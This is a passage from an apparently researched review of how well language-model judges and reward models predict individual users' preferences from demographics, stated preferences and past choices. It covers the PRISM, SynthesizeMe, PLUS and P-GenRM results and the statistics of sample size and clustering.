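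PRISM has no retest, because the participants who returned after two years judged new replies. He and colleagues say that their study also lacks one. When Kirk's group showed returning participants the preferences they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that the statements still held. This supports using the statements as profiles, but people can keep the same principles and still choose differently between two replies.

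As a substitute, Kirk and colleagues compared the ratings and the ranking that each participant gave to the same four conversations in one sitting. The top-rated conversation was also ranked first in 68.8% of trials. Chance agreement is 25% with four options but 50% with the two options behind the 68.0% above, so the figures aren't comparable. A same-sitting comparison can overstate consistency, because it misses changes of mood or need between days and people may remember their first answer. It can also understate consistency, because rating and ranking are different tasks.

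Rating replies and choosing between them can give very different results. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared ratings of single replies on a scale of 1 to 7 with direct choices between the same replies. The two disagreed in 58% of human comparisons. "Equal" counted as a separate answer, so two ratings of 6 and a preference for one reply were a disagreement. The disagreements were concentrated among replies that annotators saw as close in quality. People also use rating scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, the share of scores at either end of the scale ranged from 10% for one annotator to 81% for another. Someone who gives mostly 1s and 5s creates many ties that a ranking would have to break.

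With a baseline and a ceiling, a researcher can compute the share of available headroom gained:

(judge − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

If the unconditioned judge is 60% accurate, the persona-conditioned judge 63% and the ceiling is 75%, the profile has gained 3 of the 15 points available, for a score of 20%. With a ceiling of 70%, the same judge's score is 30%. If the baseline is instead a pooled reward model with 65% accuracy, the score with a 70% ceiling is −40%. Readers can interpret the score only if the report names the baseline, measures all three accuracies on the same kind of pairs and gives the uncertainty of the ceiling. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the trained model predicted 72.8% of the "much better" choices, and the retest rate was 73.9%. The retest rate is based on 46 repeats and its interval runs from roughly 61% to 87%, so the small gap between the two figures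 is weak evidence that the model is near the ceiling.

### How many pairs and users a two-point gain requires

Gains from profiles are often only a few points, so a test can easily be too small to detect them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formulas for comparing two models on the same questions. For each pair, let D be 1 if only the persona-conditioned judge is right, −1 if only the unconditioned judge is right and 0 otherwise. The average of D is the personalization gain. To detect a true gain δ with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent pairs needed is

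n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Var(D) / δ²

Var(D) is the share of pairs on which exactly one judge is right, minus δ². If that share is 20%, as in the example with 110 corrected and 90 spoiled predictions, Var(D) is 0.1996 and detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 3,920 pairs. Testing the judges on separate sets of pairs would take about 9,300 pairs for each, if their accuracies were 60% and 62%. The paired design needs fewer because it removes the noise from pairs that both judges get right or both get wrong. It also let Chen and colleagues detect a difference as small as 0.13 points, because adding one kind of personal information to a model changes few of its predictions.

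But pairs from one user aren't independent, because a profile that misleads the judge once is likely to do so again. The required number of pairs grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, as it does for pairs from one turn, but here m is the number of pairs per user and ρ is the correlation between one user's values of D. The table assumes ρ = 0.05.

| Pairs on which exactly one judge is right | Pairs needed if independent | Needed with 10 pairs per user | Needed with 20 pairs per user |
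|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,950 | 2,830 pairs, 283 users | 3,810 pairs, 191 users |
| 20% | 3,920 | 5,680 pairs, 568 users | 7,640 pairs, 382 users |
| 30% | 5,880 | 8,520 pairs, 852 users | 11,460 pairs, 573 users |

Collecting more pairs from the same people helps less and less. In the middle row, the study would need at least 196 users (3,920 × 0.05) even with unlimited pairs per user. The correlation is an assumption and the true value can be much higher, so a pilot study should measure it. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a software experiment with 13 runs per task, the corresponding factor ranged from 2.4 to 12.4.

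The standard error has to allow for the same clustering by user. For each user, the analyst subtracts the overall average from every D, adds up the results and squares the sum. Adding these squares across users, taking the square root and dividing by the number of pairs gives the clustered standard error. Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error of a model's score on a reading test with several questions per passage. An alternative is a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much users differ from one another. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) warns that the usual form of this model assumes the same correlation in every cluster, and recommends comparing the two methods. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, calculates clustered errors and sample sizes.

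PRISM has enough users to detect a two-point gain overall, but not within most countries. Its smaller national studies average 27 people. With that many people and 20 pairs from each, the smallest gain a test could reliably detect is over 7 points, under the assumptions in the table's middle row.

When researchers try many versions of a judge, some will look better by luck. He et al. tested 64 combinations of model, type of demonstration and number of demonstrations. Of these, 43 did better than the same model without demonstrations on harmlessness, and 50 did better on helpfulness. After correction for the number of comparisons, only three differences on harmlessness remained significant, and none on helpfulness. Researchers who want to try many prompts should choose one using validation users and test only that one on new users.

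## Judging from demographics and stated preferences

Demographics are the easiest kind of profile to collect. Dong and colleagues ran the first direct test of whether a judge can use them to predict real people's choices. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B on four datasets. Their appendix gives a version number for GPT-4o but none for GPT-4, so the results labeled "GPT-4" presumably come from the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. They used a basic prompt, a version that also asked for a certainty score from 1 to 100, and a version that let the judge call a tie.

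### Four tasks, one of them about chatbot replies

Only PRISM records preferences between chatbot replies. OpinionQA contains Americans' answers to survey questions, and the judge had to pick the answer a respondent gave. In Empathetic Conversations, people wrote short essays about upsetting news articles, and the judge had to pick the essay written by the person in the profile. In Personal Reddit, the judge had the same kind of task with Reddit posts.

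| Task | Llama 3 70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Reddit | 94.9% | 79.6% | 94.6% | 96.4% |
| PRISM | 72.2% | 65.6% | 72.8% | 72.0% |
| OpinionQA | 62.9% | 56.9% | 63.5% | 61.6% |
| Empathetic Conversations | 50.7% | 52.9% | 59.1% | 54.1% |
| PRISM, tie allowed | 67.8% | 53.7% | 72.7% | 68.9% |
| Empathetic Conversations, tie allowed | 37.6% | 38.4% | 41.7% | 43.0% |

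Scores on Personal Reddit are weak evidence of how well a judge predicts taste. The dataset tests whether a model can infer personal details from someone's writing. For example, a person who remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school is probably in their late forties, because the series aired in 1990 and 1991. If a profile mentions outdoor activities and only one of two posts mentions hiking, the judge just has to match the texts. Dong and colleagues also make this point, comparing the task to textual entailment, or checking whether one statement follows from another. GPT-4 averages 72.5% over the four datasets but only 65.1% without Personal Reddit.

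The PRISM evaluation used the first 1,000 samples from the file of rated replies, and only opening turns. It excluded pairs whose scores were within 10 points of each other, which makes the test easier. It also excluded refusals, which makes the test harder by removing easy pairs, and replies written by the judge's own model, so that a judge couldn't favor its own writing. The first 1,000 samples aren't a random selection, and the appendix doesn't give the number of participants they cover. If the file groups replies by participant, that number could be small.

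The profile contained nine demographic facts but not the participants' constitutions or their ratings of what matters in a reply, so the 72.8% is a result for demographics alone.

GPT-4's score on PRISM with a tie option is puzzling. Dong and colleagues report that the models rarely called a tie, though about 20% of the items in both datasets were ties. A judge that never called a tie and was right on 72.8% of the other items would score about 58%, yet GPT-4 scored 72.7%. Either it recognized most of PRISM's ties, contrary to what the paper reports about the models in general, or the scoring differed in some way. On Empathetic Conversations, adding the tie option lowered scores by about as much as one would expect from models that rarely called ties.

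### The gain over a judge without a profile

The appendix also reports accuracy without a profile. Its caption attributes the results to Command R+, but the scores listed beside them for judges with a profile are GPT-4's. The personalization gain depends on which model produced the scores without a profile:

| Dataset | Accuracy without profile | Gain if the model was GPT-4 | Gain if it was Command R+ |
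|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 68.5% | 4.3 points | 3.5 points |
| OpinionQA | 57.5% | 6.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Empathetic Conversations | 49.8% | 9.3 points | 4.3 points |

Of the three datasets, judges are most accurate on PRISM but gain the least there from seeing a profile. Even without one, a judge can read PRISM's two replies and pick the better one. In Empathetic Conversations, a judge without a profile has no information to base its choice on and scores at chance, so any improvement must come from the profile.

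The PRISM gain of 4.3 points is also uncertain. If exactly one of the two judges was right on 20% of the 991 pairs, and the pairs were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 1.5 to 7 points. It would be wider if the pairs came from few users.

### Persona sparsity and two sets of ablations

Dong and colleagues name persona sparsity as a major cause of the errors, meaning that the facts in the profile often have no bearing on the choice. If they are right, accuracy should rise as relevant facts are added and fall back toward the no-profile level as those facts are removed. They tested this with an ablation, removing parts of the input to see what each contributed.

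The OpinionQA results fit the explanation. Going by the printed counts (some of the printed percentages don't match them), GPT-4 was right about 58% of the time when given only one trait, hardly better than the 57.5% without a profile. Its accuracy was 61.2% with location, education and ethnicity together, and 63.4% with the full profile. The full profile included political party and ideology, which are probably the most useful facts for predicting survey answers, but the ablation didn't test those two alone.

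In the preprint, Dong and colleagues tested religion as the single trait on PRISM, which they had judged less important than the other traits. In the published version, they replaced religion with location, ethnicity and education, testing each separately.

| Profile on PRISM | Appears in | GPT-4 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion only | Preprint | 723 of 995 (72.7%) | 672 of 1,001 (67.1%) |
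| Location only | Published version | 500 of 853 (58.6%) | 480 of 914 (52.5%) |
| Ethnicity only | Published version | 500 of 818 (61.1%) | 461 of 913 (50.5%) |
| Education only | Published version | 514 of 860 (59.8%) | 485 of 914 (53.1%) |
| Location, education and ethnicity | Both | 698 of 988 (70.6%) | 679 of 1,001 (67.8%) |
| All nine traits | Both | 720 of 991 (72.7%) | 720 of 1,001 (71.9%) |

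According to the preprint, GPT-4 did as well with religion alone as with all nine traits. In the published figures, however, GPT-4 with one trait did worse than the 68.5% reported for a judge with no profile, and Command R+ fell almost to chance. It is hard to see why learning a user's education would stop a judge from recognizing the better reply, although a thin profile can mislead it.

The single-trait runs in the published version also cover fewer pairs, and it is unclear why. If the runs started from the same 991 pairs, the missing ones can't account for the drop. Even if GPT-4 had been right on all of them, its accuracy would be only 64% to 68%, depending on the trait. The published appendix still includes the remark that removing traits barely changed GPT-4's certainty on PRISM. That was roughly true of the religion run, but GPT-4 made no high-certainty predictions in the new single-trait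 runs. A change in the pairs or the processing seems more likely than a real effect of the traits. The single-trait figures for PRISM should not be used as evidence until someone repeats the runs on one fixed set of pairs.

The preprint attributes its result to the large quality differences between PRISM replies. This can only be part of the explanation, since a judge without a profile still gets nearly a third of the pairs wrong. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that PRISM participants rated the replies they chose about 28 points higher on average than the others, but a model judge's scores for the two groups differed by only about 5. The judge's smaller gap also casts doubt on the explanation, but it isn't decisive, because a judge that uses a narrow range of scores could still rank most pairs correctly.

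### Strangers with the same profiles

A judge may predict wrongly because the profile lacks the necessary information or because the judge fails to use it. To help separate these causes, Dong and colleagues gave 30 American crowd workers the same profiles and instructions as the models. Each worker judged 30 OpinionQA items, and three workers judged each of the 300 items.

GPT-4 picked the respondent's real answer on 187 items (62.3%), and the majority vote of the three workers was right on 190 (63.3%). Individual workers averaged 59.6%. GPT-4 evidently wasn't missing a clue in the profiles that people find obvious.

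The workers also tended to make the same mistakes. Two people who are each right 59.6% of the time and make independent errors should agree on 0.596² + 0.404² = 52% of items, but the workers agreed about 60% of the time. On some items, then, the profile probably led most readers to an answer the respondent hadn't given.

All this suggests that the profile sets much of the limit, but it doesn't show that 63% is the most anyone could get from it. Crowd workers guess from general impressions of groups such as older religious Republicans, and a model trained on thousands of survey answers might guess more accurately. Dong and colleagues also asked crowd workers to predict only survey answers, not PRISM choices, where people might be better or worse than a model at noticing which reply is good.

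### How much demographics explain

Regression can measure the information in a profile without using a judge. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, used ten datasets in which several people rated the same texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony. They fitted a model that predicted each rating from the rater's traits, with a separate baseline for each text. They report that traits explained between 1.4% and 10.6% of the variation in ratings (R²), although their table includes one dataset at 0.5%. The texts explained up to about 70%. Neither explained the remaining 25% to 70%.

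For comparison, traits and attitudes explained 72% of the variation in Americans' presidential votes in 2012. So traits can be highly informative, but mostly for questions like voting, where people in the same group tend to answer alike.

An R² of a few percent sounds like nothing, but it can correspond to a visible gain in accuracy. If two answers are equally common and the judge picks each half the time, a judge with accuracy a has a correlation of 2a − 1 with the true answers. Squaring this gives R², so

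a = (1 + √R²) / 2

R² values of 1.4%, 10.6% and 72% then correspond to accuracies of 56%, 66% and 92%. The conversion is rough because most of the ten datasets use five-point scales. Still, GPT-4's 63.5% accuracy on OpinionQA would correspond to an R² of about 7%, within the usual range for demographics.

Hu and Collier also tested whether language models use the available information. They chose 21 questions from the 2012 election survey and predicted 600 people's answers from smaller and larger sets of traits. The models generally explained more when a regression did, and the best 70-billion-parameter model recovered 81% of what the regression explained. But when the regression explained less than 10%, as it does for most of the ten rating datasets, the models often explained almost nothing. So both the profile and the judge limit how well answers can be predicted, and the judge tends to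 miss information when the profile contains little of it.

The results for individual models were uneven. Adding a profile raised GPT-4's kappa from 0.12 to 0.20 on irony but lowered it from 0.24 to 0.20 on one toxicity dataset. Hu and Collier's regression left out interactions between traits, so the traits may carry more information than the regression figures indicate.

### Training, larger models and other wordings

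*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training helps models make better use of demographics. The study fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on about 147,000 ratings from five tasks, adding each rater's age, gender, race and education to the text. These traits improved predictions of how raters seen in training would rate new texts, but the gain for new raters was negligible.

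The improvement came mainly from raters whose combination of traits was unique in the test set, which let the model identify them and recall how they tended to rate. Raters with common combinations showed no consistent gain, and giving the model an ID number for each rater worked better than giving it their traits. A judge trained on PRISM should therefore be tested on users it hasn't seen, because nine demographic facts are easily enough to single out one of 1,500 people.

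Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, also tested on new raters, using five datasets with demographic information. They trained a model with and without that information and compared the error on held-out answers. Demographics reduced the error only slightly, and generally not by a statistically significant amount, except on OpinionQA, where political affiliation helped a great deal. PRISM, one of the five datasets, has 20 demographic variables, but its roughly 8,000 ratings left wide error bars, so demographics could still have given a gain of a few points there.

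*Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Its method for training models on user profiles gave neutral or negative results when applied to PRISM's categorical profiles. However, a language model produced the training labels by guessing what such users would prefer, so these third-person labels may have contributed to the poor results as much as the profiles did.

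Dong's four judges are old by now, but *LLM-as-a-Demographic* gives some reason to doubt that a stronger model would get more out of the same facts. It tested how well 23 open-weight models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, could predict demographic groups' ratings of texts for politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. Among models trained to follow instructions, larger ones matched human ratings much better (a correlation of 0.85 with the logarithm of model size). But the benefit from adding a profile had essentially no correlation with size (0.016 across all 23). Of the 12 instruction-trained models, the profile helped five, made no difference to two and hurt five. The largest model tested is well behind the best ones of late 2026, so the pattern might not hold for those.

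The same experiment shows that a profile can improve a judge's agreement with people without making the judge reflect the group described. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judges rated the politeness of workplace emails 0.38 on average, while people rated it 0.58. Adding almost any profile raised the judges' ratings, which brought them closer to people's. But only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction that the group actually differed from everyone else. A swapped-profile control would reveal this problem, because the wrong profile would improve agreement about as much. Dong and colleagues didn't report one, so part of their gain on PRISM could have a similar cause.

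Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, found that presenting demographics in an interview format, or suggesting them through a name, can reduce stereotyping and bring answers closer to those of real people. A poor result with one wording of a profile is therefore weak evidence about how other wordings would perform, although better wording can't add facts missing from the profile.

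### Stated preferences

In PRISM, many of the preferences users state for chatbots hardly distinguish one user from another, although they ought to be more relevant than age or marital status. Chen and colleagues report average importance ratings of 90 out of 100 for helpfulness, 89 for factual accuracy and 87 for fluency. Nearly everyone wants helpful, factual replies, so including this preference in a persona gives the judge little information about a particular user. Users differed more on how important it was for a model to reflect their own values, which they rated 54 on average.

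Chen and colleagues handled this by looking at how important each participant rated a quality compared with the other six. Whether these relative priorities matched behavior depended on how the researchers measured the quality. For example, participants who cared more about creativity tended to favor replies from models that other participants considered creative, but not replies that scored higher on the text feature meant to capture creativity. People may well be right about what they value but see it in something other than the features the researchers counted.

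Participants' written requests for shorter or longer answers predicted how much weight they gave length in their ratings, but their relative priorities did not. Those who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight, and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more. This was true even when the request came from an earlier conversation, so it wasn't just a comment on the reply being rated. A question about preferred answer length is therefore likely to improve a profile more than another slider about quality.

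None of this improved predictions of users' choices much; the most useful personal information added just 0.13 points. However, Chen's models used slider scores and text features, while a language model can also read a participant's constitution, which may be far more specific. For example, the student who asked about the Romanovs didn't want an assistant that answers "I don't know", and a judge could apply that directly to a pair in which one reply declines to answer. But PRISM participants generally gave refusals low scores, so even this preference would seldom distinguish her from other users.

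## Judging from a user's past choices

A user's past choices are more direct evidence of taste than demographics or survey answers, because they are the same kind of behavior the judge has to predict. But they don't come with reasons, so Ryan and colleagues developed SynthesizeMe to infer them. A language model proposes possible reasons for some of a user's choices, checks them against the same user's other choices, and writes a persona from the reasons that fit. The result is a text prompt for an ordinary model judge, which needs no further training.

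### How SynthesizeMe builds a profile

For the median PRISM user in the benchmark, who has 22 pairs, the procedure works with about 11 training pairs and 4 validation pairs. There are four steps:

1. **Guess the reasons.** The model sees a training pair and nothing about the user. It speculates about who might be choosing and what that person would like, then predicts the choice. If the prediction is wrong, the procedure discards the reasoning.
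2. **Check them on other choices.** Ten trials on random subsets of the training pairs produce ten sets of explained choices. The procedure keeps the set that helps the judge most in predicting the validation choices.
3. **Write the persona.** The model turns the surviving explanations into a short description of the user.
4. **Select demonstrations.** The model explains the training choices again, this time with the persona in its prompt. Another ten trials select the examples that work best on the validation pairs.

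One PRISM participant, User 1118, for example, had conversations about a kale salad, the television series *Welcome to Wrexham* and the effect of organized religion on society. According to one of the personas written for this user, they preferred recipe details to a chatty introduction, a warm tone about the series, and a qualified view of religion. In the first step, a model could explain the salad choice by a taste for practical detail or by a taste for getting to the point. Both explanations predict the right reply, so neither would be ruled out. Only a validation pair in which the more detailed reply is also slower to get to the point could distinguish them.

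Ryan's team had ten models write a persona for this user, and the personas conflict. Llama 3.3 70B described someone who appreciates detailed information, while Llama 3.1 8B described someone who prefers useful replies to elaborate or overly detailed ones. GPT-4o-mini emphasized nuance and balance. A judge's predictions could easily differ depending on which persona it received.

Some of a persona's content may not come from the user. Ryan's team used an automatic optimizer to improve the instructions for writing personas, and the instructions for Llama 70B mention a liking for contemporary approaches, an interest in art and a wish to create positive change. Gemini 2.5 Pro's persona for User 1118 includes all three, though nothing in the conversations about salad, football and religion obviously suggests them. Anyone using generated personas can check for this by reading a few dozen and looking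 for recurring phrases.

Four validation pairs are also a weak check. If ten candidate sets were all useless and the judge made an independent 50/50 guess on every pair, it would still get all four right with at least one set about 48% of the time.

Ryan and colleagues tested whether the personas fit their users by having GPT-4o-mini compare each persona with what a participant had written about the ideal assistant. GPT-4o-mini rated Llama 70B's personas a strong match for the right participant in 56.1% of cases and for a random participant in 46% to 47%. The personas therefore contain some information specific to the user, but much of what they describe would also fit many other people.

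### Accuracy on the filtered PRISM pairs

The table gives accuracy on PRISM pairs that passed the benchmark's three filters. "Improved instructions" means that the smaller models wrote personas using the instructions optimized for Llama 70B.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, no profile | 51.65% | 52.80% | 54.35% |
| Judge, demographics | 54.95% | 54.06% | 53.89% |
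| Judge, running memory | 50.86% | 54.17% | 54.20% |
| Judge, persona only | 51.12% | 53.66% | 53.84% |
| Judge, demonstrations only | 51.70% | 54.93% | 57.76% |
| Judge, persona and demonstrations | 51.52% | 53.30% | 56.99% |
| Judge, persona, improved instructions | 52.21% | 54.95% | – |
| Judge, persona and demonstrations, improved instructions | 52.09% | 55.24% | – |
| Pooled reward model | 61.66% | 64.29% | 63.50% |
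| Pooled reward model with personas | 61.53% | 63.11% | 64.03% |
| Pooled reward model with personas and demonstrations | 61.24% | 62.74% | 63.44% |

The 95% margins are about 1.25 points for the judges and 1.7 for the reward models. These margins correspond to about 6,200 independent verdicts from the judges and 3,000 from the reward models. The judges' figure is about twice as large, probably because they saw each pair in both orders and the calculation counted the two verdicts separately. If so, the judges' margins are too small. Neither set of margins seems to allow for the clustering of pairs by user.

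With Llama 70B, the demonstrations raised accuracy by 3.4 points, while demographics, the persona and the running memory (a list of facts about the user, modeled on ChatGPT's memory feature) made no detectable difference. Adding the persona to the demonstrations didn't help. There was no swapped-profile control, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from using each user's own demonstrations.

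The 3B model shows the opposite pattern. Demographics raised its accuracy by 3.3 points, and no version of SynthesizeMe did as well at that size. But the demographics condition used Dong and colleagues' prompt, which asks for an answer straight away, whereas the prompt without a profile asks the model to reason first. A small model may simply do better when it answers directly. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, reran the comparison with larger models and found that demographics added less than 1 point for an 8B model and about 0.2 for a 70B model. (This is a different team from the one behind the Community Alignment dataset.)

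Ryan's team also tried SynthesizeMe with models from other families:

| Judge on filtered PRISM | No profile | SynthesizeMe | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 55.14% | 55.95% | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 56.32% | 57.37% | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 56.22% | 56.74% | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.07% | 58.90% | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56.97% | 57.80% | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.66% | 58.36% | 1.7 |
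| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.51% | 57.76% | 1.3 |

The Qwen figures are averages over five runs, and the others come from a single run. Most of these gains are too small to confirm individually with a test of this size. It is more persuasive that all seven are positive, although the tests share the same users and pairs. On Chatbot Arena, SynthesizeMe slightly lowered the accuracy of both Gemini 2.5 models. Ryan and colleagues suggest that Google may have tuned these models on the public Chatbot Arena data, which would explain why they score high without a profile.

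### Why a model that knows nobody can win

The best judge in either table reached 58.9%, while a pooled reward model built on Llama 8B reached 64.3% with no information about who was asking.

This can happen because much of what makes a choice predictable is shared between users. Suppose that 80% of users lean toward longer replies and 20% toward shorter ones, and that each user follows that lean in 65% of choices. A pooled model that always picks the longer reply is right 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 59% of the time. A judge without data on other users has to infer each user's lean from that user's earlier choices. If it goes by the majority of three earlier choices, it gets the lean right 72% of the time and the next choice right 57% of the time. It needs seven earlier choices to match the pooled model. A judge given every user's true lean would be right 65% of the time.

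A typical PRISM user probably doesn't have seven relevant past choices. The user's 11 training pairs come from a few conversations, and many may have nothing to do with the trait that decides the next pair. On Chatbot Arena, accuracy with SynthesizeMe rose by about 0.8 points for each additional past choice, but there was no such pattern on PRISM. Ryan and colleagues think this is because PRISM participants had only five or six conversations, so more pairs often meant a longer conversation on the same topic.

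The comparison isn't fully even, though. The pooled models trained on tens of thousands of PRISM choices, so they could learn what this group liked about these chatbots' short replies. The judges could use only their general standard for a good reply and the user's few examples. The training data also included pairs that the benchmark's filters had removed. The last filter probably lowers a judge's accuracy more than it lowers the accuracy of a reward model with different tendencies. A developer without a large set of choices from similar users couldn't train such a model, and a judge with demonstrations might then be the best option.

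Adding personal information to the pooled model is a fairer test of its value, and it made no clear difference. Personas raised accuracy by 0.5 points with Llama 70B, well within the margin of error, and lowered it by 0.1 points with the 3B model and 1.2 with the 8B model. This test was somewhat weak, because about 40% of the PRISM training pairs came from users with too little data to build a persona.

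A generic reward model can outscore a personalized one even without in-distribution training. On Ma and colleagues' benchmark, where the labels come from written rubrics, a SynthesizeMe reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 58% to 62%, depending on the topic. An off-the-shelf 7B reward model with no information about the user scored 66% to 75%, probably helped by differences in general quality between the paired replies.

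### Training the summary to be useful

SynthesizeMe writes a persona and then tests whether it helps. *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a model to write useful summaries. In its method, PLUS, one model summarizes a user's past conversations, and a reward model reads the summary before scoring two replies. The reward model learns to give the reply the user chose a higher score. The summarizer learns by reinforcement and earns a higher reward when its summary leads the reward model to give that reply a higher probability. Training alternates between the two models.

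For artificial users who valued either helpfulness or honesty, a reward model trained on GPT-4o's summaries was 59.3% accurate. Accuracy was 69.9% with a much smaller summarizer that was trained alongside the reward model. So a summary can read well without being much use for prediction, which may be why SynthesizeMe's personas helped so little on their own.

Nam's team trained on 1,000 PRISM users and predicted choices in held-out conversations. PLUS reached 62.9% accuracy, compared with 59.8% for a pooled model, 60.1% for a model given the raw past choices and 60.4% for one that represented each user as a list of numbers. Nam and colleagues call the improvement marginal.

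The baseline was also small. Every reward model in this comparison had half a billion parameters, and PLUS added a 3-billion-parameter summarizer. Ryan's larger pooled models scored about as well or better on pairs chosen to be hard, so a larger pooled model might close the 3-point gap. The 62.9% applies only to users in the training data. For new users, PLUS and the other personalized models did poorly.

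Nam's team also had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 judge PRISM pairs using PLUS summaries. Accuracy improved by 19.5% for GPT-4o but only 2.9% for GPT-4.1. The two models are closely related, so a gap this large is a reason to check GPT-4o's accuracy without the summary before crediting the summary with the gain.

### P-GenRM and the pooled baseline

P-GenRM, from a team at Alibaba, reports a clear lead over the pooled model on the filtered PRISM pairs. Its judge is a language model that writes out its evaluation. The judge uses three of the user's past choices to infer a persona suited to the current question, then derives weighted criteria and scores each reply against them. For example, a user might care most about specific suggestions when asking for music but want several viewpoints when discussing moral responsibility.

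Training had three stages. The model first learned to imitate a filtered set of evaluations written by OpenAI's o3. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for predicting the user's choice and, to a lesser extent, for covering preferences that the user had stated or a model had inferred. The last stage gradually added harder pairs.

| Method on filtered PRISM | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | o3 |
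|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, no profile | 52.04% | 54.02% | 56.34% |
| Judge, past choices | 56.24% | 57.11% | – |
| Judge, SynthesizeMe | 54.70% | 58.19% | 58.49% |
| Judge, P-GenRM's prompt without its training | 58.33% | 61.61% | 63.87% |
| Pooled reward model | 63.27% | 63.44% | – |
| P-GenRM | 65.32% | 66.21% | – |
| P-GenRM, averaging 24 evaluations | 68.06% | – | – |

These are averages over five runs, with standard errors between about 0.5 and 1.2 points. Simply putting past choices in the prompt worked roughly as well as the whole SynthesizeMe procedure. It did better with the 8B model and slightly worse with the 70B model.

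The o3 result is perhaps the most useful for someone who can't train a model. With P-GenRM's prompt, o3 gained 7.5 points and matched the pooled reward models. Besides past choices, that prompt includes the participant's written wishes for the assistant and ratings of which qualities had mattered in earlier choices. A tester who copies the prompt needs to leave out the ratings from the conversation being tested, because they could reveal the answer.

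In a separate experiment on 15% of the PRISM data, Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested how well o3 judged when given different kinds of information about the participant. It was right on 62.4% of pairs without a profile, 63.3% with demographics, 64.0% with a persona it had inferred and 64.2% with the participant's written wishes. Combining the persona, wishes and quality ratings gave 66.2%. These results are a poor basis for ranking demographics against written wishes, because the differences between single kinds of information are small and most of the printed prompts also include past choices.

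P-GenRM beat the pooled model by 2.1 points at 8B and 2.8 at 70B. It isn't clear how much of this gain comes from using the user's history, because P-GenRM also reasons before it scores and is trained in three stages, while the pooled model does neither. Comparing P-GenRM with a model trained the same way but without user history would settle this. The ablations instead removed training stages and rewards, and showed that reinforcement learning mattered most. Accuracy at 8B was 57.1% after the first stage alone and 63.8% after the second.

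Some other results suggest that the user's own history matters. When P-GenRM based its evaluations only on the preferences of eight similar users, accuracy fell to 57.7%. On Chatbot Arena, accuracy was 59.8% with one past choice, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. The size of the jump at three is odd, however. P-GenRM was trained on everyone's choices, so it should have learned what users generally prefer even when each user's history was short, yet with one or two past choices it scored below the pooled model's 67.2%.

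The team also grouped PRISM users by inferred preferences and weighted every group equally, regardless of size. On this measure, the 70B pooled model's accuracy fell nearly 3 points from its ordinary score to 60.6%, while the accuracy of the 8B P-GenRM barely changed, at 65.2%. One would expect this if the pooled model serves common tastes best and personal history helps with rarer ones.

The 68.1% figure needs more caution. To get it, P-GenRM generated 16 evaluations from the user's own preferences and 8 from those of similar users, then combined the scores. With 16 of each, accuracy dropped to 64.6%, below the result with a single evaluation. The 68.1% is also the best of several settings reported on the same test data.

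The newest models in these PRISM tests are o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how the frontier models of late 2026 would do. Gemini 3 Flash was the best frontier model on Ma and colleagues' benchmark, but that benchmark has no first-person labels.

### Whose past choices help?

Good results with past examples are easy to find outside PRISM. *SenseJudge* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had a model write a preference statement for each of ten labeled pairs in a category, then kept the combination of statements that best reproduced the annotators' labels on those same pairs. Four judges improved by 5.9 to 8.8 points on new pairs. However, ten labels are few for choosing among 1,023 possible combinations, and the labels came from only three annotators. The final judge also took a majority vote over several statements, which might raise accuracy even if the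 statements described someone else.

Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, ran a cleaner test of whether it matters whose examples a judge sees. Experts with at least five years of experience scored about 300 product ideas based on patents, on six dimensions such as technical validity and market size. The team compared three judges: one with only the scoring rubric, one that also had examples scored by other experts, and one that had examples scored by the expert whose score it was predicting. The judges with examples saw up to nine, none about the patent behind the idea being judged. Comparing these two judges amounts to a swapped-profile control, which the PRISM results for SynthesizeMe lack.

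The measure was Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, but can take account of how far apart two scores are. The rubric-only judge was near zero on many dimensions. Other experts' examples usually helped, and the target expert's own examples usually helped more. The results for GPT-5 mini show how much this depended on the dimension:

| Dimension | Other experts' examples | Target expert's examples |
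|---|---|---|
| Specificity | −0.083 | 0.084 |
| Technical validity | −0.042 | −0.012 |
| Innovativeness | 0.235 | 0.233 |
| Competitive advantage | −0.028 | −0.119 |
| Need validity | 0.189 | 0.404 |
| Market size | 0.048 | 0.257 |

Using examples from the expert being imitated, rather than from another expert, made a large difference for need and market size but none for innovativeness. Experts agreed with one another comparatively well on innovativeness, with alphas of 0.33 for ideas in language processing and 0.46 in materials chemistry, and if experts share a standard, a model can learn it from any expert's examples.

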